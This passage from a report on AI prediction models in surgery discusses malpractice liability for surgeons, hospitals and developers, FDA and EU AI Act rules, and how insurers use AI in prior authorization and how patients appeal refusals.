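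The table gives the probable result in each of four cases. It is a forecast, because courts have decided hardly any of these questions.

| Case | Surgeon | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model, which is right | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
| Follows the model, which is wrong | Liable if a competent surgeon would have rejected the advice | May be liable for its surgeon's negligence, or for adopting or running the model carelessly | May be liable if a defect or a missing warning caused the injury |
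| Overrides the model, which is right | Liable if her own choice fell below the standard of care | May be liable for its surgeon's negligence | Probably not liable |
| Overrides the model, which is wrong | Probably not liable, because the error did no harm | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |

Suppose a model predicts that Carol has a 2% risk of a serious infection after a knee replacement. The surgeon operates, and Carol gets one. That alone does not show that the model was wrong, because 2 in 100 such patients would be expected to get an infection. If the estimate was sound and a competent surgeon would have operated, Carol probably has no claim.

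Suppose the model predicted 2% only because it never received a blood test that suggested an existing infection. If the surgeon had seen the result and operated anyway, the model's prediction would be a poor defence. If the hospital's computer system had lost the result, Carol would have a better case against the hospital. If the software treated missing tests as normal without a warning, she might have a case against the developer. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that most legal experts still hold the clinician responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, and that a patient could also sue the hospital that employs the clinician.

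A surgeon's liability for overriding a correct warning is less certain. If the model predicted a 20% risk and the surgeon operated without precautions, Carol's lawyer would find the warning in her record. Sánchez says a clinician who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. Basile and colleagues add that a precise, documented risk calls for specific measures, such as extra screening for infection, a single room or closer follow-up. They also expect surgeons to need stronger reasons for departing from a model once researchers have validated it externally.

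When a surgeon overrides a wrong prediction, the patient usually avoids injury and so has nothing to sue over, and the surgeon gets no legal credit for her good judgement.

In 2019 W. Nicholson Price and colleagues published an analysis in the medical journal JAMA that also distinguishes between models recommending standard care and those recommending unusual care, which makes eight scenarios. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that they concluded doctors face liability only if they depart from standard care and an injury results. This happens in two of the eight scenarios, when a doctor follows bad advice to give unusual care and when she rejects good advice to give standard care. A doctor who rejects good advice to give unusual care would not be liable, even if the patient is harmed as a result.

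The law therefore encourages surgeons to use AI to confirm what they already planned, which wastes the predictions most likely to improve a decision. Gerke still considers this the safest use, but she told Medical Economics that opinion may be shifting. In a study she cites, potential jurors thought it reasonable for a doctor to follow a correct AI recommendation. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a 2026 report on a randomised trial, compares several theories of how people judge such cases. One is that they excuse a doctor who follows the AI whatever it recommends, and another is that they care only whether the doctor gave standard care.

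Price and colleagues expect courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they hold doctors liable for rejecting its advice, according to HealthExec. If so, surgeons may for a time be legally safe whether they follow a good model or ignore it.

Even a careless surgeon is liable only for harm she caused, which can be hard to prove. Suppose Carol's surgeon could have cut her risk of infection from 10% to 6% by treating a skin problem first, but operated at once, and Carol got an infection. Of 100 patients operated on at once, ten would get an infection, and treating the skin first would have prevented four of those infections. The chance that operating at once caused Carol's infection is therefore about 40%. Courts usually ask whether negligence was more likely than not to have caused the injury, so Carol would probably lose, although some American states allow claims for a lost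 chance. If treating the skin first would have cut the risk to 4%, the chance would be 60% and she could win. An ordinary risk model cannot provide these chances of causation, because they depend on how much the treatment reduces the risk.

Courts have yet to settle when a model becomes part of standard care, or how much testing a hospital must do before relying on one, and they have had few chances to do so. Basile and colleagues found no court decisions on AI in orthopaedic decision-making. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article which reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

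Some questions about responsibility may never reach court, because contracts between hospitals and software companies can shift liability before anyone sues (Medical Economics, 2025). A hospital that agrees to cover the developer's losses could have to pay for a defect it had no way of finding.

### Whether anyone is answerable

Basile and colleagues raise a more radical worry, that nobody has enough control over an AI system's actions to take responsibility for them. They imagine a surgeon operating on the left knee by mistake, while software advises her to turn the implant to suit the right knee. Because the advice fits the knee she should be operating on, it is hard to say whether the software has made an error, let alone whose error it is.

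The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. People are responsible only for what they control.
2. Nobody controls the particular output of a complex model.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible when the output causes harm.

The first premise is too narrow. A hospital cannot control which patients will react badly to a drug, but it can still answer for how it chose, stored and prescribed the drug. In the same way, people can answer for choosing the model's training data, deciding to buy the model and using it for Carol. In the knee example, the surgical team is plainly responsible for operating on the wrong side, whatever the software advised.

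*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from an American surgeons' society, asks whether other parties share responsibility when a surgeon acts on a model's advice. According to Leivaditis and colleagues, it answers that risks can come from the system, the clinician who uses it, or the institution that introduces it. Each source points to a different responsible party, and more than one may be at fault.

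The public and doctors also divide the blame. In an American survey that Leivaditis and colleagues cite, people were asked who should be liable for an error made with AI's help:

| Liable party | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| Software company | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| Healthcare organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Physicians were more likely than the public to blame companies and hospitals, but more than half of them still held the clinician liable. In focus groups, 18 surgeons from the EU and the United States also accepted that they remain responsible when they use AI.

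When responsibility is shared, a patient may know that someone was at fault but be unable to prove who. The developer might blame the hospital's data, and the hospital might blame the surgeon. Good records of what data the model received, which version ran and what the surgeon did next would help. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, can also help because it treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect in complex technology.

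Basile and colleagues also suggest considering no-fault compensation, which would pay injured patients without assigning blame. That would solve Carol's financial problem, but the hospital would still owe her an explanation of why the decision went wrong.

Responsibility should also depend on how much freedom each party has to decide. If a hospital's rule directs the decision, the hospital should be responsible for the rule, and the surgeon only for how she uses any power to make exceptions.

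### When software counts as a medical device

Regulators try to catch bad models before they injure anyone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
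2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history and test results.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis of its advice independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that measures the angles of the spine on a scan fails the first condition, so it is a device. A program that sends its recommendation only to the patient would fail the third. For most surgical prediction models, the fourth condition is the difficult one. Leivaditis and colleagues say the FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support also emphasises it.

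EuroSCORE II should pass as reviewable fairly easily, since a surgeon can read its weights and work out the result herself. No surgeon could retrace the calculation of a gradient boosting model, so the developer would have to explain the data, the method and the model's limits well enough for her to judge the advice herself. A recommendation of "do not operate" with no explanation would be hard to defend as reviewable.

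The fourth condition resembles the distinction between advisory and directive use. If a developer intends a hospital to follow the model's output automatically, it can hardly claim that surgeons are meant to review that output first. But the condition concerns what the developer intends and provides, so a hospital could buy exempt software and then make it very difficult for surgeons to reject its advice.

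The same law also excludes administrative software, including software for processing claims and determining eligibility for benefits. A model might therefore need FDA review if Carol's surgeon used it for advice, but a similar model might not if an insurer used it to decide whether to pay.

If software is regulated as a device, changing it can require further review. FDA guidance from 2025 lets developers describe planned changes in advance, including how they will test each one and assess its effects. This suits models that need regular recalibration, such as EuroSCORE II.

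### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets additional requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many that are also medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it, and must be aware of people's tendency to rely on it too much. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

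Giving a surgeon the right to reject a prediction, but not the time or information to do so, would not satisfy this duty. The Act does not forbid using predictions to direct treatment, so a hospital could let one set the default for Carol's treatment if a competent person could understand and override the prediction.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, surgical models in the EU must still comply with the existing rules for devices and data.

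Basile and colleagues criticise the Act for treating AI like a conventional device. A system might start as low-risk and become high-risk as it takes in data from real patients, and they think the Act does not deal with this change adequately. Koliou and colleagues argue that complying with the law does not show that a model suits a particular hospital's patients.

EU data-protection law already protects people against decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same might apply to a surgical prediction that hospital staff almost always follow, but that question is still open.

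### How refusal of payment decides

An insurer can decide Carol's treatment without advising her or her surgeon. Under prior authorization, the insurer may refuse to pay for an operation it did not approve beforehand. The surgeon sends the patient's records, and the insurer checks them against its criteria. It then approves the request, refuses it or asks for more information.

After an insurer refuses to pay, the surgeon may still recommend a knee replacement, and Carol may still want one. But if the operation costs $30,000 and she has $5,000, she cannot have it. A prediction used this way controls access to surgery (step 4 on the five-step scale), even if everyone at the hospital regards it as advisory.

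Insurers already use AI in these reviews. William Kemp, a spine surgeon in Richmond, Virginia, says in Becker's *7 spine problems AI still hasn't solved* that insurers use it to check whether patients have had the required physiotherapy and scans. He believes it is slowing down care. Practices have responded by using AI themselves. Duke Orthopedics, for example, reports more approvals and fewer calls with insurers' doctors since it started using AI in its requests.

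Kemp describes a paperwork check that does not predict the patient's outcome. An insurer that refused to cover Carol's surgery because of her 32% chance of improvement would go much further. It would need to know how much surgery adds to her chances, and it would be applying its own threshold to a decision that depends on her values.

Payers nevertheless have a reasonable case for some kind of review. Surgeons disagree widely about when to operate, and many earn more if they operate. Patients with good insurance may have little reason to question the cost, which other people then share through premiums or taxes. Some operations also do not work. In 2002 a trial led by the surgeon Bruce Moseley found that rinsing or trimming the inside of an arthritic knee relieved pain no better than a sham operation. Refusing to cover these procedures for arthritis alone protects patients from unnecessary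 surgery and saves the payer money.

The case for letting a payer refuse to cover an operation is strongest where trials show that the operation rarely helps anyone, because the payer then needs no prediction about the individual patient. The case is much weaker for an operation such as knee replacement, where the right choice depends on the patient's preferences. The payer also has a conflict of interest, since it saves money by refusing, whether or not the refusal is right.

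### Medicare's WISeR model and California's SB 1120

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some disabled people, has traditionally required little prior authorization. In January 2026 it began a six-year test of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the test, private companies use AI and human reviewers to assess requests for certain treatments.

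The list Medicare published in 2025 includes arthroscopic surgery for an arthritic knee, fusion of vertebrae in the neck, cement injections for fractured vertebrae and several kinds of nerve stimulator. It does not include knee replacement. If Carol, who is 66, lived in Ohio and had traditional Medicare, WISeR could affect arthroscopic surgery on her knee but not a knee replacement.

Under the published terms, software may help to assess a request, but only a licensed clinician can decide that it does not meet Medicare's requirements. A surgeon can also skip prior authorization, and the company then reviews the claim after the operation and before Medicare pays. The operation therefore remains available in principle, but someone has to accept the risk that Medicare will not pay.

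Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse in doubtful cases.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. The software must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on a group dataset.

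Under the rule about group data, a plan in California could not base a refusal on Carol's phenotype-based prediction of 32% without considering her own circumstances, such as her bereavement. But the rule only bars decisions based "solely" on group data, so the prediction could still influence the reviewer heavily.

Requiring a human decision does not guarantee a careful one. A doctor who signed 300 refusals in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each. California's law also does not cover everyone in the state, because federal law exempts employers that pay directly for their workers' care from most state insurance rules.

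### Appealing against a refusal

The quickest remedy is often a peer-to-peer review, a call in which the surgeon explains the case to a doctor who works for the payer. If that fails, most Americans with private insurance can make an internal appeal. The insurer must normally decide within 30 days if the treatment has not yet taken place. Patients can then ask for an external review by an independent organisation, which normally has 45 days to decide. Urgent cases take no more than 72 hours at each stage. Californians in plans that the state regulates can ask for an independent medical review.

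Under WISeR, a surgeon can resubmit a refused request with more evidence as often as she likes, and can ask to speak to a reviewer. If she operates anyway and Medicare refuses the claim, the ordinary Medicare appeals process applies. Appeals go first to the contractor that handled the claim, then to an independent reviewer, a judge, an appeals council and finally a federal court.

Appeals correct only the mistakes that someone challenges. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 operations, ten of the patients appeal, and all ten win. The insurer could truthfully say that it corrects every mistake that patients challenge, even though the other 90 go without an operation it should have covered. Patients who are ill, poor or unsure of their rights are probably the least likely to appeal.

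When people insured through a private employer sue their insurer for refusing coverage, federal law generally lets them recover only the refused benefit, not compensation for the harm the refusal caused. An insurer that blocked Carol's operation might therefore owe only the cost of it, while a surgeon who wrongly turned her away could face a negligence claim for her injury.

An appeal is also of little use if the refusal letter gives only "not medically necessary" as the reason, because Carol would not know what to challenge. If a prediction contributed to the refusal, the letter should give the percentage, the threshold and the facts the model used, so that her surgeon can point out an old questionnaire or a missing test result.
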